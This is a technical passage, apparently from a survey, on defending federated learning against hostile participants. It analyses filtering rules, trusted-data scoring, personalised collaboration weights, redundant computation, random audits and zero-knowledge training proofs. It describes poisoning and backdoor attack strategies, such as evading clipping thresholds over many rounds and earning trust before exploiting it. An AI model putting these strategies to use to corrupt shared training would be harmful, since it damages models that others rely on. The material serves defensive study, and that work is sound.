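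Differences between participants make the problem worse, because little corrects a false answer on inputs that only one honest participant has. Karimireddy and colleagues cite Bagdasaryan and colleagues' work and *Attack of the Tails* (Wang and colleagues, 2020) on backdoors in federated learning. They treat backdoors as a problem that was still open and separate from the attacks their theorems cover.

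## Telling a harmful update from an informative one

A limit on the size of updates lets small harmful ones through, including those that build a backdoor. A participant would be safer if it could recognise and reject harmful updates. The ideal test would apply an update to the model and find the largest error the new model makes on any possible input. Raynal and Troncoso point out that nobody can run this test, since there may be unlimited inputs and a participant knows only some of them. Most filters instead measure how far an update lies from a reference point, while others check how well the updated model does on data that the participant holds.

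In the 2025 version of their paper, Raynal and Troncoso say they prove that neither kind of filter can remove the risk of manipulation without also preventing learning. They conclude that such filters are unsuitable for medicine or self-driving cars, where a wrong output can injure someone.

### Recognising harm and learning alone

Their argument compares two games. In the first, a referee prepares one benign update and one harmful update, picks one at random and shows it to a participant. The participant must say which kind it is, using its own data and perhaps other information, such as the other updates from that round. The referee may construct the harmful update in any way, so the game covers attackers who know the filter and adapt to it.

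In the second game, the participant gets only its own data. It must produce a model whose expected loss over all inputs is within ε of the lowest possible.

Raynal and Troncoso then ask how much better the participant would do in the second game if it had everyone's data, and call the difference its learning potential. A hospital that has never treated a certain rare disease has a high learning potential if other hospitals have records of it, while a hospital whose records already cover everything has almost none. The measure also applies to a server that learns on the participants' behalf. A server with low learning potential could train the model itself and send it out.

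The claim is that anyone who can win the first game can also win the second, and so gains nothing from the others.

### Filters that measure distance

Raynal and Troncoso test the distance-based rules Multi-Krum, self-centred clipping and RoFL. Self-centred clipping is centred clipping that uses the participant's own update as the reference and has a threshold δ. RoFL uses zero as the reference, and participants supply cryptographic proofs that their updates are shorter than a limit set by the server.

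A threshold wide enough to let in a large correction also lets in an equally large lie. In the temperature example, suppose a participant reads 20.8 degrees when the true temperature is 20. It averages its own reading with those within δ of it, so the result can't be more than δ away from 20.8. With δ = 0.5, the result stays above 20.3 however many honest participants there are. With δ = 3, it can reach 20, but the participant would also accept a liar's report of 23.8, which is as far from 20.8 as an honest reading of 17.8.

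Under the first theorem, if some threshold separates benign updates from harmful ones without error, the participant can learn the task alone to any accuracy. According to the proof sketch, setting up such a filter takes the same knowledge as telling which updates help learning. The participant could therefore try updates near the reference until it finds good ones, and build its model from them. The search may take impractically long, but the second game sets no time limit.

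If the filter isn't perfect, an attacker can stay below the threshold in every round and let the changes add up. Raynal and Troncoso estimate the number of rounds this takes as the distance to the attacker's target model divided by the threshold, δ. For a distance of 50, this gives 100 rounds at δ = 0.5 and ten rounds at δ = 5. A lower threshold delays the attacker, but it also slows down honest participants with useful information. The estimate is pessimistic for a rule that averages updates, because one accepted update among n moves the average by 1/n of its length, and honest updates may move it in the opposite direction.

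### What the attacks did

The experiments use an attack that cancels the other participants' updates and adds the attacker's target, as in Blanchard and colleagues' lemma. Raynal and Troncoso adapted it for self-centred clipping. The target is a model with every weight set to zero, which gives the same output for every input.

In one test, 18 honest and two hostile participants trained on handwritten digits with thresholds of 0.5, 1 and 5. Raynal and Troncoso conclude from their analysis and tests that no threshold inherently both allows learning and guarantees a robust model.

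They also tried two tasks from published work. In the first, ten participants, two of them hostile, learned to predict diabetes from medical records. Under all three rules, the honest participants ended up with models that answered "no diabetes" for every patient. These models had an error rate of only 32%, because most people in the data don't have diabetes. The best error rate in the original study was also 32%, so the error rate alone would suggest that the attack had failed, even though the models were useless. If a constant answer does as well as the best published model, the task was also a poor test of how much accuracy an attack can destroy.

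In the second task, eleven cars, one of them hostile, learned to predict the steering angle from a photograph of the road. The error stalled at about 0.25, compared with 0.107 in the original study. Shorter training may explain some of the gap, since these runs lasted 300 epochs (passes over the data) and the original lasted 3,000. But it is unlikely to explain why, with Multi-Krum and RoFL, the model predicted an angle of zero for every photograph. With self-centred clipping, each car had its own model, and all of them predicted angles that were much too small.

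These attacks worked against three rules. Raynal and Troncoso argue that attackers will keep finding ways around better rules of the same kind. They cite an attack by Ozfatura and colleagues that finds the most damaging update within the limit set by centred clipping. Ozfatura and colleagues stopped their own attack by moving the reference point at random, but Raynal and Troncoso expect other attacks to defeat this defence.

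### Filters that test updates on local data

A participant can also judge an update by its effect on the model. Raynal and Troncoso study two filters that do this. With RD-SVM, a participant measures the loss of each received model on its own test data and rejects any model with a higher loss than its current one. With error-rate rejection (ERR), the participant builds one model with each update and one without it, then drops the f updates that raise the error rate most.

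Both filters use the participant's data S as a substitute for all possible inputs. Write L_S(m) for the average loss of a model m on S and L(m) for its expected loss on all inputs. Suppose S is so representative that the two differ by at most ε/2 for every model. The participant could then judge any update well. But it could also train alone, by choosing the model m with the lowest loss on S. If m* is the best model overall, then

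L(m) ≤ L_S(m) + ε/2 ≤ L_S(m*) + ε/2 ≤ L(m*) + ε.

The first and last steps hold because S is representative, and the middle one holds because m has the lowest loss on S. Therefore, if a dataset is representative enough to estimate every model's loss accurately, the model with the lowest loss on it is nearly optimal.

For the other direction, Raynal and Troncoso consider a participant that would learn a lot from someone else's data. Those data must cover inputs that its own data don't represent, and it can't judge updates accurately on those inputs. They state in their second theorem that success in the two games is proportional. Their proof sketch gives these two arguments but doesn't derive a constant of proportionality.

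The researchers tested this on handwritten digits with ten participants. Nine each held a random sample of 5% to 15% of the training data. The researchers varied the tenth participant's data and counted how often that participant judged updates correctly. They called an update harmful if it failed the filter's own test on the full set of digits.

With a random 10% of the training data, the tenth participant accepted 31.5% of the harmful updates under RD-SVM and 36.9% under ERR. When it had examples of only two digits, half of the updates it accepted were harmful. It judged updates much better once it had examples of eight of the ten digits. A server that judged updates the same way faced the same trade-off.

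All the participants in this test were honest, so the "harmful" updates were by-products of ordinary training. Raynal and Troncoso argue that an attacker who tried to evade the filter would succeed more often. That's plausible, but the percentages count every harmful update equally, whether it does serious damage or almost none. Ten percent of the training data is about 6,000 images. If a model misreads 3% of digits, a sample of that size gives its error rate to within about 0.2 percentage points, so the filter should detect a drop in accuracy of one or two points. Many of the updates it wrongly accepted were therefore probably only slightly harmful.

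Some of ERR's mistakes may also come from always dropping f updates. If a round contains more than f harmful ones, some get through even if the participant measures every error rate perfectly.

### Limiting harm without perfect recognition

The first theorem rules out perfect recognition of harmful updates by a participant that still has something to learn. It doesn't cover a filter that is right 99% of the time, or one that lets lies through but limits their effect. Robust statistics has always aimed to limit the effect. A median, for example, can limit the influence of false readings without identifying them, and it may even return one of them.

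Suppose ten participants average their thermometer readings using self-centred clipping with δ = 3, and one of them is hostile. The hostile participant's reading counts for a tenth of the average, so it moves the result by at most 0.3 degrees. An honest participant's expected squared error is about 0.21, or about 0.38 if the hostile participant sees all the readings and knows the true temperature. Either is much lower than the expected squared error of 1 it would have alone, even though it can't tell the false reading from an honest one. The false reading may differ from its own by as much as a useful correction would, but the nine honest participants together have more influence on the average than the hostile one.

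The proof sketch also leaves out where many rules get their reference point. The theorem gives the participant only its own data in both games, but Multi-Krum computes its reference from everyone's updates. A participant that filters well with this reference may succeed because most participants are honest. It would lose the reference if it left the group, so its success in the first game doesn't show that it could win the second.

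The theorem's lack of a time limit also matters, because recognising a good model is often far easier than finding one. If a model has only 1,000 weights and each can take two values, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible models, too many for a participant to search even with a perfect test. The participant would still benefit from others who proposed good candidates. The theorem shows that such a participant has enough information to learn alone, but it may lack the computing power. Raynal and Troncoso acknowledge that this step of the proof is inefficient.

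Resistance still reduces accuracy, as Yang and colleagues proved, but a participant can weigh that loss against what it gains from the group. Raynal and Troncoso acknowledge that some applications, such as advertising, may be able to accept the remaining risk.

### Checking with less data than learning needs

The argument about local data rests on the assumption that a participant can judge every possible model. In practice, a participant only has to judge the few models that others propose, which can take much less data.

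Suppose a participant has 100 trusted examples and wants to estimate a mean in d dimensions, where each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1. Others propose two answers, one exactly right and the other 0.5 away from it. The participant projects its examples onto the line through the two answers and picks the answer closer to their average. Along that line, the average has a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1. The participant chooses wrongly only if the average is off by more than 0.25 toward the wrong answer, which happens about 0.6% of the time.

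| Dimensions d | Typical error when learning alone | Chance of choosing the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.6% |

In 10,000 dimensions, the examples are almost useless for learning, but they are enough to tell the right answer from the false one. If the two answers were closer together, the participant would make more mistakes, but each would do less harm. Charikar and colleagues also relied on choosing being easier than learning when they used a little trusted data to pick from a list of candidates.

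The advantage depends on keeping the trusted examples secret. In 10,000 dimensions, their average typically lies 10 away from the true mean. An attacker who knows the examples can propose that average as its answer, and the participant will prefer it to the true mean. The attacker can also propose a point further in the same direction, almost 20 from the true mean, that is still closer to the trusted average than the true mean is. The participant would then do worse than if it had learned alone. Secrecy is hard to maintain over thousands of rounds, since every new model that a server sends out reveals something about the data it used for checking.

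### A hundred trusted examples

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, built a defence around a small trusted dataset. The server collects about 100 clean examples, for instance by paying people to label images. In every round, it computes its own update g₀ from these examples and gives participant i's update gᵢ a trust score

cᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀)),

where the cosine is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in opposite directions. It then stretches or shrinks every update to the length of g₀ and takes their average, weighted by the trust scores. The server doesn't need to know how many participants are hostile.

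The combined update can't be longer than g₀. Each rescaled update has a component of cᵢ‖g₀‖ in the direction of g₀, so the weighted average has the component

‖g₀‖ · Σcᵢ² / Σcᵢ,

which is positive if any score is. Even a hostile majority therefore can't make the model move against the direction that the trusted data suggest. It can still push the model sideways.

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on five sets of images and one set of smartphone motion data. With fewer than 100 trusted examples and between 40% and 60% of participants hostile, the models were as accurate as those trained by plain averaging without an attack. For handwritten digits, the error rate was 4% both for FLTrust with 60% hostile participants and for plain averaging without an attack. A network trained on only 100 digits would normally make far more mistakes, so the server could use updates that it could not have produced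 itself. This is the best evidence here against the claim that judging updates is as hard as learning. Raynal and Troncoso class FLTrust as a distance-based filter, so they intend their first theorem to cover it, but FLTrust never has to recognise hostile updates perfectly.

The attackers in these tests knew the method and all the updates, including g₀. They searched for the updates that would push the model furthest in a single round against the direction it would otherwise have taken. The tests didn't cover attacks planned over many rounds. For example, hostile participants who know g₀ can copy it. If 60 out of 100 do so and the honest updates have a trust score of 0.3, the copies get 83% of the weight, and the model learns mainly from the server's own 100 examples. The hostile participants would then remove much of the benefit of pooling without sending any update that looks wrong.

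The theory behind FLTrust is much weaker than the experiments. For losses with a single minimum, Cao and colleagues bound the final distance from the best model by a quantity proportional to

√(d/|D₀|),

where d is the number of weights and |D₀| the number of trusted examples. The bound holds for any number of hostile participants. Neither the number of honest participants nor the amount of data they hold appears in it, and learning from the trusted examples alone gives an error of the same order. The theorem therefore doesn't show any gain from collaboration. It could hardly do so, since it also has to cover the case where everyone is hostile. As stated, it also promises steady progress towards the best model even when the step size is close to zero and the model hardly moves, so it must need a condition on the step size that the statement omits.

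### Inputs that the trusted data do not cover

The theorem assumes that the trusted data and the participants' data come from the same distribution. In experiments, Cao and colleagues found that the method works as long as the two distributions don't differ too much. They also found that it can do worse if the server includes its own update in the average with full trust, because the server's few trusted examples may not represent the task.

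The central part of Raynal and Troncoso's claim still holds here. A participant can't guarantee that an update is harmless on inputs its own data don't represent, and those are often the inputs it most wants to learn about. When the participant in their test had seen only two digits, it had no basis for judging how an update affected the model on the other eight. A hospital with no cases of a rare disease has the same problem when another hospital sends an update about it.

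A few cases of a rare disease might be enough to check an update about it, even if they are too few to train a model, but the hospital needs to have those cases. If the disease affects one patient in 1,000, a random set of 100 trusted records has only about a 10% chance of including a case, and the hospital would need about 3,000 records for a 95% chance. Searching for cases deliberately works better, but the hospital can do this only if it knows the disease exists. A defender checking for a backdoor may not know what to look for, because only the attacker may know which mark triggers the false answer.

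## Choosing how far to rely on others

A participant that can't tell a harmful update from an informative one can still limit the damage by giving the group's result less weight than its own. Allouah and colleagues worked out how much weight is best when every participant trains its own model. Participant i looks for the model θ that minimises

(1 − λ) · hᵢ(θ) + λ · h̄(θ),

where hᵢ is its own loss, h̄ is the honest participants' average loss, and λ is the collaboration level, from 0 for learning alone to 1 for full collaboration. Since the participant doesn't know who is honest, it can't compute h̄ exactly and has to estimate it with a robust rule.

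### The best weight for estimating a mean

Suppose the thermometers hang in different rooms, so each participant has its own true mean μᵢ. Participant i has m readings with variance σ² and average ŷᵢ. Its estimate is

(1 − λ) · ŷᵢ + λ · F(ŷ₁, …, ŷₙ),

where F is a rule with robustness coefficient κ. When there are many honest participants, Allouah and colleagues' bound on the expected squared error is three times

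(1 − λ)² · σ²/m + λ² · Dᵢ² + λ² · κ · (σ²/m + Δ²).

The first term is the noise in the participant's own readings, which matters less the more the participant relies on the group. The second term is the error from accepting an answer that suits the other rooms better than one's own, where Dᵢ is the distance between μᵢ and the average of the honest participants' true means. The third term is the error that hostile participants can add. Δ² is the average of Dⱼ² over the honest participants, so σ²/m + Δ² is roughly the variance of the averages the honest participants send. Halving λ divides this term by four.

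The sum is smallest at

λ* = (σ²/m) / ((1 + κ) · σ²/m + Dᵢ² + κΔ²).

λ* is close to 0 for a participant that differs greatly from the others. If all the true means are the same, λ* is 1/(1 + κ). This is below 1 whenever κ is above 0, because the participant knows its own readings are honest but can't be sure of the group's result.

The table uses the settings of one of the paper's simulations, where n = 600, m = 20, σ = 15 and the true means have a standard deviation of 2. Learning alone then has an expected squared error of 225/20 = 11.25. The table assumes κ = f/(n − 2f), the smallest value possible for any rule, and leaves out the factor of three.

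| Hostile participants f | κ | Best λ | Squared error at the best λ | Squared error at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 4.6 | 7.8 |
| 150 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 5.7 | 11.6 |

These values are optimistic. The proved coefficient of a trimmed mean with f = 100 is about 1.9 instead of 0.25, which would lower the best λ from 0.59 to 0.26. The factor of three in the proof is needed to cover attacks, but not when nobody is hostile and the group uses the plain mean. With this factor, the bound for f = 100 is about 14, compared with 11.25 for learning alone, so the bound by itself doesn't prove that collaboration helps. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may not be tight in general.

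The simulations are better evidence that it does help. They combined nearest-neighbour mixing with a trimmed mean, and the best λ followed much the same trends as the formula. With 150 hostile participants, a well-chosen λ gave half the error of learning alone, as in the table. When the true means were close together, the best λ was close to 1. With 100 hostile participants, it stayed below 1 however noisy the readings were. But the hostile participants only flipped the sign of their reports, and the true means were centred on 10, so a typical false report was around −10, far from the honest ones.

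The best λ also differs between participants. With f = 100 and κ = 0.25, it is 0.75 for a participant whose true mean equals the group's average and 0.22 for one whose true mean is 6 away from that average.

### Setting the weight without knowing the threat

In practice a participant doesn't know f, Dᵢ or Δ. The formula helps here, because the sum above can be rewritten as

(σ²/m) · (1 − 2λ + λ²/λ*).

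The error equals that of learning alone at λ = 0 and λ = 2λ*, where λ* is the best weight. Any weight strictly between these values improves on learning alone, and half the best weight keeps three quarters of the possible gain. A participant that is unsure should therefore choose a lower λ. It can use the tolerated number f̂ in place of f, since an f̂ that is too high makes λ too low, which is the safer mistake.

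The participant can estimate σ²/m from its own readings, but Dᵢ is harder to estimate. In the example, noise in its own readings makes the squared difference between its average and the honest group's larger than Dᵢ² by 11.25 on average, so it can't reliably detect a Dᵢ² of 4. It could instead assume that it is typical and estimate Δ² from the spread of everyone's reports, using a measure of spread that a minority can't distort much. Allouah and colleagues also used the average spread in place of Dᵢ² when they computed λ* for their simulations. An unusual participant that assumes it is typical will rely on the group too much.

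Another option is to hold back some data and choose the λ that works best on them. *Decision-Focused Federated Learning Under Heterogeneous Objectives and Constraints* (2026) does this to blend each participant's own model with the group's model after training, trying every λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. This method requires no knowledge of f or of the differences between participants, but according to the paper, the choice may be noisy if the held-back data are few or unrepresentative.

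The noise can be severe. Suppose nobody is hostile in the example above and a participant holds back five of its 20 readings. The average of those five has a typical error of 6.7, while the participant's own estimate and the group's typically differ by only 4.4. The participant would pick exactly 0 or 1 about four times in five, although the best value is about 0.79. Its expected squared error would be well below the 11.25 of learning alone, but higher than the 4.0 it would get by adopting the group's result.

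Testing on held-back data also won't reveal a backdoor triggered by inputs missing from that data, so the participant may give a high weight to a model that has one.

### When learning alone is best

For classification, Allouah and colleagues use gradient descent. In every round, each participant sends its model to all the others, who return their gradients for it. The participant uses a robust rule to combine these gradients, gives the result a weight of λ and its own gradient a weight of 1 − λ, and takes a step. This takes a lot of computation, since with 20 participants, each one computes gradients for 20 different models in every round.

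For strongly convex losses and long training, the error bound has a term for hostile participants of order λ²κG², a term 2λΦᵢ for differences in data, and a sampling error that falls as λ rises. Φᵢ is the most by which any model's expected loss can differ between participant i's data and the honest group's. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is smallest at

λ* ≈ (√(P/m) − Φᵢ) / ((f/n) · G²),

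or at the nearest end of the range if this is below 0 or above 1. P measures how complex the class of models is. For example, take P = 10, Φᵢ = 0.1, G² = 2 and a hostile share of 10%. With 250 examples per participant, λ* is 0.5, and it falls to 0.25 if the hostile share doubles. With 1,000 examples or more, λ* is 0.

By this formula, a participant should learn alone once it has about P/Φᵢ² examples, even if nobody is hostile. The formula for the mean never gives a λ* of 0, because the difference between participants adds an error proportional to λ², and a small enough λ always reduces noise by more than that. In the classification bound, the difference adds an error proportional to λ, which can outweigh the reduction in noise at every λ. Both formulas come from minimising upper bounds, though, so a λ* of 0 doesn't prove that the group's data are useless to the participant.

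In experiments on handwritten digits, 20 participants, of whom three, six or nine were hostile, had 32 or 64 images each. With three or six hostile participants, a λ strictly between 0 and 1 gave the best accuracy. With nine, full collaboration gave accuracy below 50%, and a lower λ could improve it substantially. These results fit the formula for the mean, which gives a λ of at most 0.82, 0.57 and 0.18 for three, six and nine hostile participants, even if all the honest ones have identical data. On a second task, recognising phishing, when each participant had more examples, it took a smaller share of hostile participants for learning alone to beat full collaboration. Allouah and colleagues picked the best λ after seeing the results, so a participant that has to choose in advance would do somewhat worse.

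Learning alone can also be best in an entirely honest group. *Collaboration Equilibrium in Federated Learning* (Cui, Liang et al., 2021) gives an example in which participants' datasets are nested, each containing all the smaller ones. The participant with the most data gains nothing from the others and leaves. The one with the second most could have learned only from the first, so it leaves too, and eventually nobody collaborates. The example depends on the smaller datasets containing nothing new. If they were independent samples, even the participant with the most data would gain from them.

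### Pulling a personal model towards a shared one

Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, proposed a cheaper kind of partial collaboration. The group trains one shared model w in the usual way, and participant i also trains a personal model v that minimises

hᵢ(v) + (ρ/2) · ‖v − w‖².

The second term pulls v towards w with strength ρ (the paper calls it λ). If a participant estimates a mean with the loss ½(v − ŷᵢ)², the solution is

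v = (ŷᵢ + ρw) / (1 + ρ),

which corresponds to a collaboration level of ρ/(1 + ρ). With nobody hostile, the best ρ according to Li and colleagues' formula gives a level of 0.74 in the example with 600 participants, the same as Allouah and colleagues' formula.

The two formulas differ when there are attackers. Li and colleagues assume that hostile participants' true means scatter randomly around the same centre as everyone else's, only more widely. If 100 of the 600 have a standard deviation of 20 instead of 2, the best level only falls from 0.74 to 0.73, because their errors mostly cancel. If those 100 all erred by 20 in the same direction, they would move the plain mean by 3.3, about the typical error of a participant working alone, and they could choose a much larger error. Most of the paper's experiments use the plain mean for the shared model, so if ρ is fixed, an attacker can still move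 every personal model as far as it likes.

The experiments included such an attack, in which hostile participants scaled up their updates to dominate the average. The table gives the honest participants' average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Clothing, no attack | Clothing, 50% send false labels | Clothing, 50% scale up updates | Characters, no attack | Characters, 50% send false labels | Characters, 20% scale up updates |
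|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model, plain mean | 91.1 | 85.5 | 27.5 | 80.4 | 72.7 | 31.4 |
| Learning alone | 87.6 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 62.8 | 62.7 | 62.0 |
| Ditto | 94.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 83.4 | 76.2 | 61.3 |

Ditto did best without an attack and against false labels, even when half the participants were hostile. Against the strongest attacks it did about as well as learning alone, so the personal models prevented a disaster but the participants gained nothing from one another. (Another table in the paper gives 65.0% instead of 61.3% for the last case, which would put Ditto slightly ahead.)

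These results depend on choosing ρ well. Each participant used held-back data to choose among 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 under strong attacks, and among 0.1, 1 and 2 otherwise. Participants with fewer than four held-back examples used a fixed value, 0.1 under strong attacks and 1 otherwise. Li and colleagues assume that participants can tell whether an attack is strong. An attacker who behaves well until participants have settled on a high ρ could do more damage than these tests suggest.

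Updating the shared model with a robust rule gives Ditto more protection. When 10% of participants scaled up their updates, clipping raised Ditto's accuracy on the characters from 69.5% to 81.3%. When 20% did so, the shared model with clipping alone had an accuracy of 6.1%, while Ditto with clipping reached 67.2%. Li and colleagues left backdoor attacks to future work.

### Choosing similar collaborators

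A participant can rely only on those who resemble it, instead of relying less on everybody. This reduces the error caused by differences among honest participants, but a hostile participant can pretend to be similar.

Werner, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning*, have each participant send its model to the others and average the gradients that come back close to its own. To find them, the algorithm draws a ball around its current estimate of the group's centre. Gradients inside the ball count as they are, and those outside count as if they were at the centre, so they don't pull at all. For reports with variance σ², the squared error is of order

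σ²/k + σ³/s + βσs,

where k is the number of similar participants, s is the distance between different groups' means and β is the hostile share. The first term is the usual sampling error and the second is the cost of working out who belongs to which group.

The third term grows with s because the theorem uses a ball whose radius grows as √s. Hostile participants can therefore send values further from the centre when the groups are far apart. For example, with 100 participants in four groups of 25, σ = 1, a hostile share of 5% and all constants set to 1, the error at s = 10 is 0.64, compared with 1 for a participant alone. At s = 20 the error rises to 1.09, although without attackers it would fall from 0.14 to 0.09.

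The theorem also requires the hostile share to be small compared with the group's share of all participants. Ten hostile participants out of 100 are a small minority, but if they all imitate a group of five hospitals that treat a rare disease, they make up two thirds of the apparent group. Imitation is easy because each participant sends out the model for which it wants gradients. Participants with the most unusual data are therefore the easiest to outnumber, though they have the most reason to be selective.

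Sui, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Find Your Friends*, choose collaborators by how well their models fit one's own data. Participant i gives participant j's model a weight proportional to

e^(−Lᵢⱼ),

where Lᵢⱼ is a running average of that model's loss on participant i's data, and then averages the models' predictions using these weights. If no other model helps, it can put all the weight on its own. The method was the only one in their comparison that consistently beat learning alone. But the weights are sensitive, since a loss that is lower by 3 makes the weight 20 times as large. A hostile participant can earn most of the weight with a model that fits the target's ordinary data well and has a backdoor for other inputs.

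The method has a second weakness. Participants also improve one another's models by sending gradients, each multiplied by a weight that the sender computes itself. The recipient simply adds up what it receives, so one very long vector can ruin its model. The recipient might then have no good model of its own to fall back on.

### Sharing only part of the work

Some methods give each participant its own final layers and share the rest of the network. *Byzantine Resilient Federated Multi-Task Representation Learning* (2025) describes several of them. The shared layers turn an image into a list of features, and the personal layers turn the features into an answer. An attacker can't change the personal layers directly, but it can damage the shared ones. If the shared layers stop detecting a feature, no participant's personal layers can use it. Robust rules such as the geometric median can protect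 the shared layers, but they have the same limits here as for any shared model.

*One-Bit Model Aggregation for Differentially Private and Byzantine-Robust Personalized Federated Learning* (2025) trains a personal model for each honest participant alongside a global one. If participants can send only one bit per weight, a hostile participant can't exaggerate the size of its update, but it can still send the wrong direction in every round, and the effects add up.

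The server can also learn how much weight to give each participant. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) train these weights together with a single global model. They report better results than existing methods, especially when data is very uneven and many participants are hostile. In principle, a hostile participant could behave well until it has earned a large weight and then exploit it. Because everyone receives the same model, an honest participant with unusual data also can't choose how much to collaborate.

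*Beyond Parameter Space* (2026) criticises robust methods for judging similarity only by the distance between models' weights or gradients. Two models with nearly the same weights can give different answers to the inputs an attacker cares about, so selecting collaborators by their gradients has the same problem.

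## Checking the work instead of limiting its influence

Robust rules and personal models limit how far an update can move the result, whether or not its sender computed it honestly. A server can instead check the computation. A gradient comes from a fixed calculation on a known model and a batch of examples, so anyone who has both can repeat the calculation and compare results. If the server discards every update that fails this check, it can average the rest without trimming or clipping, and honest participants with unusual data keep their full influence.

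### Computing everything several times

In *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018), several machines compute each gradient. Correcting for f hostile machines requires 2f + 1 copies of each gradient. With only 2f copies, the f hostile machines could all send the same false gradient, and the server could not tell whether their copies or the other f were correct. Chen and colleagues proved that any scheme that always recovers the exact sum of the gradients needs at least 2f + 1 copies on average.

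In the simpler of the two versions, the server divides the machines into groups of 2f + 1. Every machine in a group computes the same gradients and sends their sum. The server accepts the majority answer from each group and adds these answers up. With 15 machines, two of them hostile (f = 2), there are three groups of five, and each machine does five times as much work as in ordinary training. The resulting model is identical to one trained without attackers. The other version gives machines overlapping sets of gradients and uses a decoder based on the Fourier transform to find the false vectors.

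The table shows the average time per round, in seconds, for a large image classifier on 45 machines. Five of the machines were hostile, so DRACO had to compute each gradient 11 times.

| Method | Computing gradients | Communication | Encoding and decoding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 1.6 | 28.0 | 0.1 | 29.7 |
| DRACO, separate groups | 20.8 | 39.4 | 8.0 | 68.2 |
| DRACO, overlapping sets | 23.1 | 39.4 | 12.6 | 75.0 |
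| Geometric median | 1.7 | 39.7 | 212.3 | 253.8 |

DRACO took 2.3 times as long as the plain mean, which offers no protection. Computing the gradients took nearly 13 times as long, but these machines spent most of their time on communication. If computation took most of the time, DRACO would take close to 11 times as long as the plain mean. The comparison with the geometric median also favors DRACO, because a trimmed mean takes much less computation.

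Large groups with a fixed hostile share α gain little from this method. Each gradient needs 2αn + 1 copies, so n machines do the useful work of n/(2αn + 1) machines, which is always less than 1/(2α). At a hostile share of 10%, a group of any size computes gradients less than five times as fast as a single machine. For 100 machines the speedup is 4.8, while the earlier bound for momentum with a robust rule gave about nine, ignoring its large constants. Full repetition therefore suits a cluster with a few faulty machines better than an open network.

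### Random audits

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) proposes a protocol that checks only a random sample of the work. A public random seed determines each participant's batch, so anyone can recompute the gradient. Participants publish a hash of each gradient, a short fingerprint, so they can't secretly change the gradient later. After each round, they jointly draw unpredictable random numbers to choose who checks whom. Each validator spends the next round recomputing another participant's gradient instead of computing its own. If it reports a mismatch, everyone recomputes that gradient, and the group bans either the accused or the accuser.

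Suppose seven of 16 participants are hostile and one randomly chosen validator checks one other participant per round. The chance that an honest validator checks a given attacker is then about 4% per round. An attacker that attacks in 100 rounds has only about a 2% chance of escaping, but a single attack goes unpunished about 96% of the time. The group therefore also uses centred clipping to limit the damage in each round.

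The bans stop small pushes from adding up indefinitely. Gorbunov and colleagues proved that, when the required accuracy is high enough, training needs about as many rounds as it would without attackers. With only momentum and a robust rule, the proven slowdown persists however long training runs.

In their main test, 16 participants trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Seven behaved honestly for 1,000 rounds and then attacked together until the group banned them, which usually took fewer than 150 rounds. With two validators per round, which used an eighth of the computing power, the model recovered from every attack tested. One validator was enough against all except ALIE. Without an attack, strong clipping gave a final accuracy 0.6% lower than the plain mean did, and weak clipping gave one 0.1% higher. A language model also recovered with the same share of attackers, but the researchers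 didn't test it against ALIE or IPM because both were hard to run efficiently across separate machines.

Some misbehaviour, such as refusing to send data, leaves nothing to recompute. The protocol therefore lets any participant remove another, but whoever does so must leave the group too. A hostile minority can't increase its share this way, but if seven hostile participants each removed an honest one, only two of the original nine honest participants would remain.

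A banned attacker may also try to return under a new name, so newcomers have to compute gradients honestly for many consecutive rounds before their work counts. This makes an attacker's influence depend on its computing power instead of the number of names it registers. Gorbunov and colleagues describe the rule as a heuristic.

DRACO and random audits both require the checkers to see the data, so they don't suit hospitals with private records. They also require two machines to get exactly the same result, but different graphics cards can round the same calculation differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) addresses the rounding problem, but it relies on a third party that reruns the training. In one comparison, the audit took 13.5 seconds and the training took 11 seconds.

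### Proofs instead of repetition

A zero-knowledge proof lets a participant convince others that it did a calculation correctly without showing them the inputs. A hospital could publish a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes its records without revealing them, and then prove that each update came from the prescribed calculation on those records. Without the commitment, the hospital could invent new data in every round to suit an attack. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a similar system called ZkAudit, in which a model provider commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask for proofs of other properties.

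The difficulty is that such proofs take a long time to produce. The figures below come from *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025).

| Training that the proof covers | Time to train and prove, or to prove |
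|---|---|
| Logistic regression, one pass over 262,144 examples | 72 seconds, including training |
| Small network for handwritten digits, batches of 128 (VeriML) | 16.7 seconds, against 1.5 for the calculation alone |
| Network with 10 million weights, one batch of 64 (zkDL) | under 1 second on graphics cards |
| Image classifier VGG-11, one round (Kaizen) | about 15 minutes |
| Low-rank fine-tuning of a language model, one step on 2,048 tokens | 16.8 seconds |

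These systems use different hardware and offer different guarantees, so the table doesn't rank them. Some training proofs require the checker to see the model and the data, which makes them unsuitable for a hospital that needs to keep its patient data private.

At 15 minutes per round, proving 10,000 rounds of the image classifier would take 104 days. Liang and colleagues consider proving every step of training a large language model impractical with current techniques. Low-rank fine-tuning takes less computation to prove because it changes only a small set of weights. By the table's figure, proving 10,000 steps would take about two days. A laptop can check the proof of one step in under a hundredth of a second.

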